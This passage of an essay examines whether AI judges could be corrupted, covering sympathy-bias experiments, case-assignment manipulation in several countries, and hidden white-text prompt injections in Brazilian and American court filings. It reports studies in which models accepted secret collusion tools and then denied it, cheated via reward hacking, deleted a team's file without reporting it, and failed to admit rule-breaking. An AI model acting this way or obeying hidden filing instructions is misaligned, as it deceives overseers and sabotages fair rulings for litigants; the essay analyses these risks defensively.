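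The differences between groups that Posner and Saran report imply that each group upheld the conviction this often:

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic man far more often, and the precedent had no clear effect on them. GPT-4o and the students followed the precedent and showed no significant response to the man's character. But the evidence that sympathy swayed the judges is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the effect comes from the first row, and the reported figures imply that only about ten judges decided that version.

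The judges' written reasons contained only ordinary legal argument and never mentioned sympathy. The bias was visible only because the experimenters had varied the defendant. This is a good reason to trust Volokh's reruns more than the explanations he would ask for.

Posner and Saran then repeated the experiment on other models. Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, and so did OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at one of the two randomness settings they tried. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic one at one setting, while Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either.

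Their explanation is that GPT-4o could not take in the whole file and worked partly from summaries, which may have removed the subtle details about character. But they also report that those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. The models may differ, in which case a court can't assume that its own AI ignores sympathy just because another one did.

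Small changes in instructions also affected the results in unexpected ways. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, the defendant's character still had no significant effect. When they asked it to assess the lower court's decision as a legal scholar rather than as a judge, character did affect its answers. A court would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever someone edits the system prompt, even if the edit seems harmless.

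*Judge AI* provides little evidence about bribery, because nobody offered the judges or the models anything. A bribe works only on a judge who wants something, but a sad life story can move even one who wants nothing for himself. An honest judge can therefore be soft-hearted, and resistance to sympathy doesn't rule out selling rulings. The experiment does show that some models can disregard an irrelevant fact in the file, which would help against a charming or famous litigant.

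### Offering a model something

A direct test would offer a model some reward for changing its decision. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), a study of AI in auditing, reports that there is little research on how language models respond to inducements. In its nearest example, models reporting to a company executive recommended cutting investment more often when the executive's bonus depended on current earnings. The models had nothing to gain, but the executive they served did. A court's AI also serves someone, and if a court president's promotion depends on clearing the backlog, the AI might find reasons to dismiss cases.

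*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes the experiment closest to a bribe offer, in which researchers offered competing models secret tools for colluding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B refused the tools when the offer described them as unfair. When the offer described them neutrally, Claude accepted one kind in 100% of trials and another in 49%, while Qwen accepted the same two kinds in 58% and 90%. Under the same neutral wording, the two models accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time, so they weren't simply accepting every offer. Some newer models accepted a tool and then denied it in their public report.

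Real bribers also avoid the word "bribe" and instead offer loans, consulting work or a donation to a good cause, so a model that refuses only when the offer sounds corrupt would be easy to get around. But these models were competing and the tools offered them an advantage, whereas an AI judge would not be competing unless its operator set it a target.

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) simulated governments in which AI models played different roles, such as the treasury and the parliament. A separate AI searched the transcripts for abuses of authority and improper exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced at least one such incident in 60% of runs under a system loosely modelled on the American federal government, and in none under a system with more collective oversight. GPT-5 mini produced at least one in 30% to 75% of runs, depending on which of three systems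 was used, and one small Qwen model did so in every run under all three.

No outsider offered these models a bribe, and they had no personal use for anything they obtained. They still behaved in ways that look corrupt, perhaps because they were trained on a lot of text about how officials behave. The exact rates are not very reliable, because each seems to be based on about ten runs, a single bad passage made the whole run count as corrupt, and the AI scorer can make mistakes, although it agreed substantially with human raters on a sample of 200 passages.

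Humans do not set a high standard for refusing bribes. In the laboratory game described in *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (2026), 99 people played judges and received bribe offers from other players. On average they rejected about 11% of the offers, and almost half never rejected one. The game probably exaggerates how many real judges would take a bribe, because the volunteers were playing for points and did not have careers at stake.

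A powerful litigant may not need to offer anything if the judge defers to him. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* cites a benchmark that measured deference to confident authority in 22 models. Advanced models went along with an authoritatively stated false claim in at most 11% of questions, while one older model did so in 80%. This is encouraging, but the questions had right answers that a model could know. In a close case there may be no such answer, and a minister's word could decide the outcome. Giving an AI judge two copies of a case file, only one of them naming the minister, would test this more directly.

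### Cheating without a motive

An AI judge with no interests could still be dishonest. AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks, even though they gain nothing from it in the human sense, by finding shortcuts that pass the checks on their work without doing the job properly. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the tracker's other rates: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still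 using and did not report it.

These were mostly computing tasks, which are very different from deciding a lawsuit. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. None of these limitations could account for a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, so a court's choice of model probably matters a great deal.

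A court could easily give its AI judge a target that it can meet by ruling unfairly. Suppose a ministry trains the AI to produce rulings that appeal courts rarely overturn. The system might learn that dismissals on technicalities usually survive appeal, and throw out the plasterer's claim over a missing stamp. The plasterer would lose even though nobody had paid for the ruling, and hotels would soon start checking claims for missing stamps.

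Cheating can also spread between systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. If a court has one AI summarise, another draft and a third check the result, it should not assume that the third will stop the other two from cheating.

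Asking the system whether it has behaved properly may not help. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported by CyberScoop, models failed to acknowledge that they were cheating. When a user challenged them, they called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time. These results seem to weaken Volokh's plan to ask a program about a suspicious difference. The rerun itself does not depend on the model's honesty, as long as the model can't tell a test file from a real one.

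### Who writes the rules

An AI judge that neither takes bribes nor cheats will apply its rules faithfully, which benefits whoever writes them. Suppose the hotel industry persuades parliament to pass a law that prevents builders from recovering payment unless the customer has countersigned every invoice. If a plasterer then sued a hotel over unpaid invoices, a human judge who thought the law absurd might find that the hotel had accepted them by its conduct. A strict AI judge would dismiss the plasterer's claim and every similar claim in the country.

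Posner and Saran think human judges who depart from the law can save the legal system from absurd or unpopular results. They point to New York, where the law told judges to set bail solely according to the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Many judges also considered the seriousness of the charge and public safety, which on one view defied the legislature. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided cases much as students do.

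That conclusion is less convincing where judges are corrupt, because a judge who is free to soften a bad rule can also sell exceptions to a good one. In a court where bribery is common, litigants might reasonably accept less wise rulings to get rid of the bribes. The trade looks worse where the main problem is a government that writes laws to favor its friends.

Bail also shows how much power lies in choosing a program's objective. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* describes an algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues trained on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City. In one simulation they set it to match the crime rate that judges achieved, and it would have jailed 40.8% fewer African Americans. In another they set it to keep the jailing rate the same and release every racial group at an equal rate, and it reduced missed court dates and rearrests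 by 23%. These goals are attractive, but a government could set worse ones just as easily. The article presents the transfer of power from human judges to advanced AI as a long-term threat to judicial independence.

A statute is at least public, so builders who dislike the countersignature rule can campaign against it. The operator could get the same result with one line in the system prompt, and the builders would never know about it unless the court published its prompts.

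## Automated case assignment and how officials got around it

Courts already use software to decide which judge hears a case, in order to stop corruption. Reformers replaced the court president's choice with a random draw. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) cites World Bank figures showing that 162 countries had adopted random assignment by 2020 to deter judicial corruption.

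Case-assignment software is the closest precedent for an AI judge. Neither can be bribed, but the software is far simpler, because assigning cases at random requires no legal judgement and anyone can work out what a fair distribution should look like. People with a stake in the result still got around it, mostly through the officials who ran the software and the settings that controlled it.

### How the software draws a judge

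Georgia's courts began using assignment software nationwide on December 31, 2017. Before that, cases went to judges in a fixed order, which the court president could often control. The Georgian Democracy Initiative's *Legal and Technical Analysis of the New System of Case Distribution* describes the new system as it stood in late 2018. When a case arrives, the program finds the available judges who specialise in that kind of dispute, generates a random number to choose among them, and logs the result.

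The judges do not all have the same chance, because each has a workload setting. A court president, for example, has other duties and takes fewer cases. The analysis gives an example in which four judges share 271 cases:

| Judge | Workload setting | Cases received | Chance of getting any one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the court president | 20% | 20 | 7% |
| B | 100% | 100 | 37% |
| C | 100% | 101 | 37% |
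| D, on loan from another post | 50% | 50 | 19% |

Each chance in the last column is the judge's setting divided by the total of all four settings, so Judge B has 100 out of 270, or 37%. A president may cut a judge's setting by up to half for health, family or other "objective" reasons. Halving Judge C's setting would raise Judge B's chance to 45%. A president who wanted Judge B to hear the plasterer's case could improve the odds this way without tampering with the draw.

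A judge who joins a court gets a setting of 300% until she catches up with her colleagues. If a Judge E joined these four, she would receive about 53% of new cases. A programmer turns the higher setting on and off by hand, and the rules do not say who should order the change. If he forgot to turn it off, or took money not to, she would keep receiving more than half of the new cases.

The program also keeps workloads even by leaving out any judge who is three cases ahead of colleagues with the same setting. In a small group, this makes the draw predictable. If only two judges hear construction disputes and one is three cases ahead, the next dispute must go to the other. A lawyer who knew the tallies could wait until then to file.

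Whoever decides which judges are in the group the program picks from has even more influence. In Tbilisi's city court, the president alone decided which judges handled each narrow subject. If a president gives construction disputes to two friendly judges, every such case goes to a friendly judge, whichever one the program picks. Six of Georgia's 29 courts had only one judge, so the program had no choice of judges there.

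Presidents also kept the power to draw up the duty rota for urgent cases and, when three judges sat together in a lower court, to choose the other two. If the software stopped working for more than two days, or for three hours when a case was very urgent, a registry official assigned cases by hand in a set order. Anyone who could predict that order had a reason to make the software fail.

Someone could also change the program itself. The Georgian analysts found its main module poorly secured and could not rule out hidden changes, while the department that was supposed to supervise the system could not properly analyse its logs. The analysts did not show that anyone had exploited these weaknesses for corruption. They considered the software a step forward because it removed most of the court presidents' power over case assignment. Some details have probably changed since, as the council that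 governs the courts amended the rules 12 times in the system's first year.

### Skopje: instructions to the clerks

In North Macedonia, prosecutors charged Vladimir Panchevski, who ran the criminal court in the capital, Skopje, with personally choosing the judges for at least 40 cases between 2013 and 2016 instead of letting a program called ACCMIS choose them at random. Most of the cases came from the prosecutors who handle organised crime and corruption, the news site Meta.mk reported.

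The alleged method required no technical skill. According to Meta.mk's account of the charges, Panchevski ordered clerks, in writing and orally, to assign certain cases by hand outside the hours when the court received new ones, and told them which judge to enter. Assignment software usually needs a manual option because judges fall ill and computers break down. The software was supposed to remove the court president's influence over assignments, but the clerks who could use the manual option worked for him.

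A court in the town of Veles sentenced Panchevski to three and a half years in prison, and an appeal court reduced this to two and a half. He had served about two weeks when the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in February 2022 and ordered a retrial, according to MIA's *Criminal Court ex-president Vladimir Panchevski to be released from prison* (2022). The outcome of the retrial is unclear, so the case is better evidence of how someone could bypass the software than of what Panchevski did.

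A subtler method may have followed at the same court. In *Ribarev v. North Macedonia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights recounts the country's judicial council's findings about Stojanche Ribarev, the North Macedonian court's acting president for part of 2017. He moved five judges from criminal cases to the section for minor offences, although the head of that section had told him it needed no more judges. The five received no new cases of either kind. The council concluded that he had moved them only to stop the software from assigning them cases from a special prosecutor, whose office dealt with a wiretapping scandal. He moved them back as soon as the special prosecutor's deadline for bringing charges had passed.

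The council dismissed Ribarev as a judge, and he contested the dismissal. An earlier inquiry had found no irregularity in the work schedule he drew up. The European court ruled only that he should have been able to appeal against his second dismissal. It did not decide whether the council was right about the transfers.

If the council was right, this kind of manipulation is much harder to see than an order to a clerk. Even if the software had drawn a judge at random for every one of the special prosecutor's cases, it would never have picked any of the five, and a log of the draws would have shown nothing wrong. To notice the manipulation, someone had to ask why five criminal judges had spent about two months in a section with no work for them.

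ACCMIS remains in use. In December 2025 a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly welcomed it but was still concerned about numerous allegations that politics influenced North Macedonia's judges.

### Moldova: blocked judges and repeated draws

Moldova made automated assignment compulsory in 2012. On December 11, 2014, anti-corruption officers arrested eight employees of the Riscani court in the capital, Chisinau. They suspected the eight of interfering with the system since 2012 to steer certain cases to chosen judges, according to CRJM's *The Civil Society Calls the Superior Council of Magistracy to Investigate* (2015), a statement by 16 Moldovan organisations. IPN's *Software for random court case assignment to be upgraded* reports that investigators also suspected someone outside the courts, possibly an IT expert.

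The judiciary's own inspectors later reviewed five Chisinau courts and found no deliberate attempt to manipulate the program. In *Manipulations in the judiciary system*, the journalist Rață (2015) compared their report with data from the state agency that held the system's records. The Riscani court received about 2,000 cases in December 2014. In more than 600 of them, someone had blocked 24 to 26 judges from the draw, leaving only one or two who could receive the case.

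The court's president said he had ordered that minor offences go to new judges because the experienced ones were overloaded. This may be true of many of the cases, but the recorded reason for the blocks was that the judges were "incompatible" with the cases, not that they were overloaded. The inspectors did not explain the 600 cases in their report. They also never examined the Supreme Court or the Chisinau appeal court, because the agency ignored their request for data. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that the system was clean, although the arrests do not prove that it was corrupt.

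Other Moldovan courts had an unusual number of repeated draws. Nationally, about 93% of cases went to the first judge the program picked. At the small court in Leova, only 19% did in December 2014, while 61% took two draws, 16% took three and 4% took four or more. The official responsible said the court had suspended a judge and redistributed his cases. This fits the many second draws well, but she could not explain the cases that took three or more.

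A clerk who can repeat the random draw can steer a case to a chosen judge without tampering with the program. Suppose a court has five judges and the hotel company has bribed one of them. A single fair draw gives the company a 20% chance of getting that judge. If the clerk can draw up to five times and stop when that judge comes up, the chance rises to 67%, and with ten draws it is 89%. Each draw is random, so an expert who inspected the program would find nothing wrong with it.

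The same trick would work on an AI judge whose rulings vary from run to run. If the plasterer would win 75% of the time, an operator who secretly favoured the hotel could, without tampering with the AI, run the case five times and file a ruling that went the hotel's way. The chance of getting at least one such ruling would be 76%. A court could prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and recording every run in a log that the operator cannot alter.

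Moldova's experience also suggests that rigging the draw can be worth the risk. A member of the council that oversees the country's judges told Rață that he knew of no judge who had been disciplined for cheating the program. He also said that the resulting rulings could not be cancelled, even when someone proved the cheating.

### Lawyers who wait for the right moment

American bankruptcy lawyers have influenced assignment without access to the software. When an individual files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the court randomly assigns a trustee as well as a judge. The trustee, usually a private lawyer, audits the debtor's finances and looks for assets to sell. Some trustees are presumably stricter than others, so debtors' lawyers have reason to prefer certain ones.

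*Manipulating Random Assignment*, a study of courts covering Chicago, Los Angeles and parts of New York, found that random assignment of trustees was failing in Chicago and New York. Trustees in the same court received substantially different kinds of cases, which would not happen if assignment were random. The researchers attribute this to lawyers who timed their filings to get or avoid particular trustees.

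The best evidence for this is that the researchers found no imbalance between trustees in cases filed without a lawyer. If a software fault had caused the imbalance, it should have affected those cases too. People who file without a lawyer are among the poorest debtors, and they bear most of the burden because they take whatever trustee they get while everyone else avoids the unpopular ones.

Los Angeles had less of this, and the study presents evidence that the city's different assignment procedure was the reason. This is one of the more hopeful findings about automated assignment, because lawyers in Los Angeles had the same motive as those in Chicago and the procedure seems to have made it harder to act on.

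In a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a company tries to reorganise and survive, but the judge can convert the case into a liquidation. Creditors without collateral usually recover more if the company survives, so they want a judge who rarely converts cases. In *Are Judges Randomly Assigned to Chapter 11 Bankruptcies?*, Hüther and Kleiner examined American filings from 2010 to 2020 and found that when hedge funds held the company's unsecured debt, the case was significantly less likely to go to a judge who often converted cases.

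The funds had invested before the court assigned a judge, so either they could foresee the assignment or someone could influence it. The effect was greatest when a fund sat on the bankrupt company's board, where it could presumably affect when and where the company filed. Companies can often choose between courts, but that does not explain the whole result, because the pattern remained when Hüther and Kleiner compared only cases from the same court office in the same year. They do not show exactly how anyone obtained the preferred judge.

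Earlier researchers found that a bankrupt company's characteristics did not predict which judge it got. Hüther and Kleiner looked at the creditors instead and found a problem. An assignment system can therefore pass a sensible test and still be open to manipulation by people the test left out.

Courts that use AI judges would give litigants a new reason to time their filings. A new version of a model may favor hotels slightly more than the old one. A hotel chain that had tested both versions on its past disputes could file its claims before the switch or wait until after it, while a plasterer with one unpaid bill would not know that the timing mattered.

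### Madagascar's port

The best measurement of corruption moving elsewhere comes from a customs office. Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, collects more than three-quarters of the country's customs revenue, excluding oil, according to Chalendard and colleagues. Importers hire brokers, who declare each shipment's contents and value. A computer then assigns the declaration to one of about 16 inspectors, who decides how much tax is due. An importer who understates the value of his goods needs an inspector who will knowingly accept the false figure, much as a litigant with a weak case needs a friendly judge.

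The official rules sent each declaration to whichever inspector had the fewest waiting. Fast inspectors therefore handled more declarations than slow ones, but each inspector should have handled roughly the same share of every broker's declarations. A typical broker filed 173 declarations in half a year. An inspector who handled 6% of the port's declarations should have received about ten of that broker's, and if she received 40, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

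Chalendard and colleagues looked for pairs like this in data from January 2015 to November 2017. They simulated fair assignment thousands of times and flagged a pair only if the inspector and broker met more often than in 99% of the simulations. They allowed for uncertainty about how fast each inspector worked. A second method that accounted for inspectors' schedules supported the result. About 10% of declarations involved a flagged pair.

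An odd pairing might still have an innocent cause, so the researchers examined what happened to these declarations. The goods carried higher taxes, and brokers had declared lower prices for them than other importers did for the same goods. Despite these warning signs, the inspectors cleared them faster, reported fraud less often and corrected the declared values less. It is hard to think of an honest explanation for all of this. The researchers observed no bribes, but they believe that brokers paid IT staff, the port manager or both to get their preferred inspectors. The port manager could reassign any declaration, and reassigned about 6% of them.

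Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the port would have collected about 3% more tax without this scheme. Two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses in a typical half-year. Inspectors were well paid by local standards, earning about $11,000 a year, 21 times Madagascar's income per person, plus a share of any fines.

The most corrupt inspectors also looked like some of the best. They collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because they arranged to receive the most valuable shipments, which produced a lot of tax even after the fraud. A manager who judged inspectors by revenue would have promoted them. Courts often judge performance by speed, and they could make a similar mistake, because a judge who sells rulings may also work quickly.

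When the researchers showed the customs director their early results, he suspended the head of the IT department and punished several inspectors. He also moved assignment from the customs service to an outside company, GasyNet, which began drawing inspectors at random with its own software on November 18, 2017. Suspicious pairings immediately fell almost to zero.

They returned about four months later. The customs computer was supposed to notify GasyNet whenever a broker registered a declaration, but IT staff had found a way to switch the notification off for short periods. GasyNet could not assign the declarations that arrived in those periods. In the year after the reform, customs staff kept 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, about 7%, from GasyNet in this way. Some belonged to honest brokers who happened to file while the notification was off, but the withheld declarations went disproportionately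 to inspectors who had been suspiciously close to the same brokers before the reform.

The researchers' figures allow a rough comparison of the fraud before and after. The second column counts only declarations that customs staff withheld from GasyNet and that also went to a suspicious pair:

| | Before the reform | In the year after it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect declarations, as a share of all declarations | 10.3% | about 2.6% |
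| Extra tax they should have produced, relative to what importers paid on them | 26% | 130% |
| Extra tax the port should have collected overall | about 3% | 2.6% |

The reform cut the number of suspect declarations by about three-quarters, but most of the revenue loss continued. The people involved seem to have used their new, riskier method on the shipments where it paid best. The researchers acknowledge that the estimates are crude, because nobody knows exactly how much tax honest declarations would have produced. There was also no comparison port, so other changes at the time could have affected the totals. Those changes would not explain why the old pairs reappeared among the declarations that GasyNet never saw.

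GasyNet's own draws were never rigged. Among the declarations it assigned, suspicious pairings were very rare, and the few that occurred by chance brought the broker no favours. The fraud had moved to an earlier step, when someone decided which declarations would enter the draw.

GasyNet could in principle catch the new method easily by comparing the declarations it had assigned with the ones that had cleared customs. Any that appeared only on the second list had bypassed it. The scheme still seems to have run for about eight months before anyone exposed it. Customs eventually eliminated the manipulation with better IT infrastructure. This took courage from managers, who faced strikes, personal threats and intimidation by politically connected firms, according to the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*.

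A court with an AI judge could compare the cases people filed with the cases the AI decided in the same way. The comparison would be less conclusive there, because a court will usually have good reasons to send some cases to a human. An official who wanted to protect the hotel company could mark the plasterer's claim as too complex for the AI, and somebody would have to read the file to see that it was not.

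### Checking whether a draw was fair

Chalendard and colleagues suggest that their method would also work on courts. In a simple version, suppose a court has 20 judges with equal workloads and receives 40 politically sensitive cases in a year. A fair draw would give each judge two on average, so one judge receiving 12 would suggest that the cases were not assigned at random.

The chance that a fair draw sends her any particular case is 1 in 20, or 0.05. To find the chance that she gets exactly 12, multiply three numbers:

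- **The chance that 12 particular cases all go to her:** 0.05 multiplied by itself 12 times.
- **The chance that the other 28 all go to someone else:** 0.95 multiplied by itself 28 times.
- **The number of ways to choose 12 cases out of 40:** about 5.6 billion.

The chance is about 3.2 in 10 million. Adding the much smaller chances that she gets 13 or more brings it to about 3.7 in 10 million.

This slightly exaggerates the evidence, because an investigator would have been just as suspicious if any other judge had received 12 cases. Multiplying by 20 to allow for this gives about 7 in a million, which is still far too small for luck to be a reasonable explanation. An investigator must also decide which cases count as sensitive without knowing who heard them, because choosing them afterwards can make a judge look suspicious.

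The result depends on how many judges could have received the cases. If only four of the 20 were eligible, each should get ten on average, and a particular judge would get 12 or more about 28% of the time. A president who had blocked the other 16 would easily pass the test. An auditor relying on it could therefore miss the kind of manipulation alleged in Skopje or the blocking of judges in Moldova. The court needs to record who was eligible for each draw, who removed the others, and why.

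The test also misses small-scale corruption. A judge who receives five of the 40 cases has more than twice her fair share, but in a court of 20 judges, at least one will receive five or more by chance in most years. Someone may need to steer only two or three cases a year to a friendly judge, and the statistics will not reveal that. Investigators would have to catch him another way, such as by checking who logged in to the system and when.

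An auditor of case assignment knows in advance what a fair result looks like. The same would be true if a court chose at random among several AI models. But nobody knows what share of building disputes an honest AI judge should decide in favour of hotels, so a program that decides cases will be much harder to audit than one that assigns them.

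## Hidden instructions and tailored wording in court filings

Most people who got around case-assignment software needed help from inside the court, such as a clerk who could repeat a draw. A litigant before an AI judge may not need anyone's help, because the AI reads whatever he files and he can include text meant only for the AI.

### Why a model may obey a filing

A court's language model receives its system prompt and the case file as one continuous text. The model has learned to use markers to tell the instructions from the documents, but nothing in its design enforces the separation. A chapter on hidden instructions in CONPEDI's *Direito, governança e novas tecnologias I* (2026), a volume from Brazil's council for postgraduate legal research, calls this separation a mere convention. If the hotel company writes "dismiss this claim" in its brief, the model will usually treat the words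 as the hotel's argument but may sometimes treat them as an order.

Prompt injection means placing text in a document to make an AI follow the author's instructions. In 2025 the Open Web Application Security Project, which ranks software vulnerabilities, listed it as the top security risk for products built on language models.

A human judge who saw such an instruction would be annoyed, so litigants hide it. Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of the bar association in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that most court tools extract the characters stored in a document and ignore how they look on the page. The judge can't see white letters on a white page, but the model reads them like any other text. Hidden text therefore lets one side approach an AI judge privately through the case file. Volokh's sealed AI judge was supposed to be safe from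 private approaches because both sides could read the same file.

The litigant doesn't have to pay anyone, and no one has to tamper with the model beforehand, as they would to create a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers).

### The labour court in Pará

On May 12, 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern Brazilian state of Pará, ruled on the claim of a man who said his employer had kept him off the books for three years. His petition contained an instruction in white type for any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command it received. The judge fined the man's two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 ($16,000), and reported them to the bar.

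Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the line seems to have been written mainly for an AI that the employer's lawyer might use. If it had worked, it would have been much like paying the other side's lawyer to do a poor job. The judge thought it could also have biased a draft judgment if the court's own tool had followed it.

The line made no difference, because the employer never responded, and the worker won part of his claim. The judge held that the lawyers committed the offence as soon as they filed the document, whether or not any AI followed the line. The rule is sensible because proving an effect would require working out what the AI would have written without the line.

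Accounts differ on who caught the attempt. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* credits the court's AI. Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, cites a report by the Brazilian news site G1 that Galileu, a generative tool used in Brazil's labour courts, flagged and blocked the suspicious text. Sagin writes that the *juízo*, which can mean the judge or the court, noticed anomalies in the document. Lerer, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, writes that a clerk revealed the text by changing the font colour.

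Judging by the ruling, Galileu probably exposed the hidden text and a person confirmed what it was. According to CONPEDI's chapter, which cites the ruling by page, the text came to light while the court was processing the petition through Galileu, and changing the font colour then made it readable. The automatic block is less certain because it rests on G1's report.

The fine is controversial because Brazil's code of civil procedure normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar, so that judges cannot retaliate against lawyers who oppose them. The judge decided that this protection did not cover sabotage of the court. Critics cited in CONPEDI's chapter consider this a dangerous loosening of the rule. They have a point, because a corrupt judge could use this exception to threaten lawyers with fines by calling their conduct sabotage.

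### Other Brazilian cases

A week before the Pará ruling, a unit that advises judges in the state of Minas Gerais warned them about hidden instructions. Its note, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), described decisions on the practice as still scarce. By July, the courts of the state of Acre had endorsed the warning in CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

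Cases from Minas Gerais itself are poorly documented. OECD's *Lawyers Use Prompt Injection to Manipulate Judicial AI Systems in Brazil*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions fines and ethical and criminal investigations over attempts to manipulate the state court's AI, but its summary is AI-written and gives no names or amounts. The evidence on a later case in Bahia has the same weakness. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* reports that Galileu detected a hidden instruction from a lawyer in Salvador and that the regional labour court fined him.

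In a clearer case, a judge in Paraíba imposed fines totalling R$32,800 on a lawyer in June 2026 for inserting hidden commands (PB Agora, *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos*, 2026). That month, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) also described cases in São Paulo, under a headline that quoted someone calling them only the tip of the iceberg.

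Brazil's Supreme Court found its first case of hidden instructions in a filing in September. A lawyer was appealing for a civil servant who had lost her post after a dispute over racial quotas. He hid the same passage twice in one filing, according to *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026). The passage contained more than 400 words of argument for his side and suggested how the court should rule. He admitted hiding it, and said that his client had not known and that he was distressed because the lower courts had not considered his point. Two justices voted to fine him R$3,242, twice the monthly minimum wage. One of them, Cristiano Zanin, said he did not use AI to analyze cases.

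A tool the court's technology staff had built to detect malicious interference found the passage, according to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). Within days the staff had caught another filing, for a man accused over the January 2023 attack on government buildings. It contained a hidden instruction for the AI to refuse all GPT commands. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports that the court fined the lawyer R$5,000. He denied inserting the line and said a colleague had given him the finished document to file.

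RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) reports that by the start of November the television programme *Fantástico* had counted 83 cases of hidden commands that Brazilian courts had identified. In one, a filing in a murder case contained an instruction for any AI to interpret it in favour of the defence. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported on November 11 that the Superior Court of Justice alone had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. Some of these may be among the 83. The numbers will probably keep rising for a while even if lawyers stop hiding commands, because courts have only recently started looking for them.

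### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

The first American sanction for hidden instructions came in a case where the court had no AI to influence. Matthew Elliott, representing himself in Connecticut, had sued the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. On July 24, 2026, he filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default", according to Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines*. In tiny white letters, he told any AI reading the motion to agree with it and grant a request that the clerk had already denied.

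A person caught this injection by noticing too much blank space on the page. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits someone working for the court. Bush and Gray (2026) write more specifically in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader noticed it himself while reviewing the file on paper. Ifrah Law also credits the judge.

After Spader warned Elliott to stop hiding text, Elliott hid jokes and a link to a cartoon clip in later filings. He said the original instruction was an "audit" to find out whether the court secretly used AI. A harmless instruction, such as one to include an unusual word in any summary, would be enough for an audit, but Elliott asked for a result in his favour.

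Spader wrote that Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, although the legal news site Above the Law reports that he uses AI carefully in his own work. He considered the attempt improper even though it could not have succeeded. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, he reasoned that a hidden message resembles a private approach to the judge because the other side can't see or answer it. He also compared it to having an automated agent secretly contact a juror.

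On August 6 the judge withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring paper copies to the court. Elliott may still use AI to prepare them if he checks the results. He told 404 Media that clerks scan paper filings, so faint text could still reach an AI. But white text would not show up on paper, and any text dark enough to print would be easier for the judge to see.

### How often hidden instructions work

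*404 Media* uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide. ChatGPT ruled against him and, when asked about hidden text, said it had noticed the instruction and ignored it. This is only weak evidence that ChatGPT can resist hidden instructions, because the motion repeated a request that the clerk had already rejected, and ChatGPT might have ruled against it anyway. A proper test would rerun the motion many times with and without the hidden text.

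Sagin expects newer models to resist simple injections better, but warns that no system is immune. After the Pará ruling, he found little public evidence that Brazilian court tools filtered hidden text automatically, and thought they relied mainly on people checking the output. The Supreme Court had a detection tool by September. In November, Luis Felipe Salomão of the Superior Court of Justice said all the systems it used in its daily work had barriers against this kind of fraud. The 40 filings show that the court can find some hidden commands, but they don't show how many it misses.

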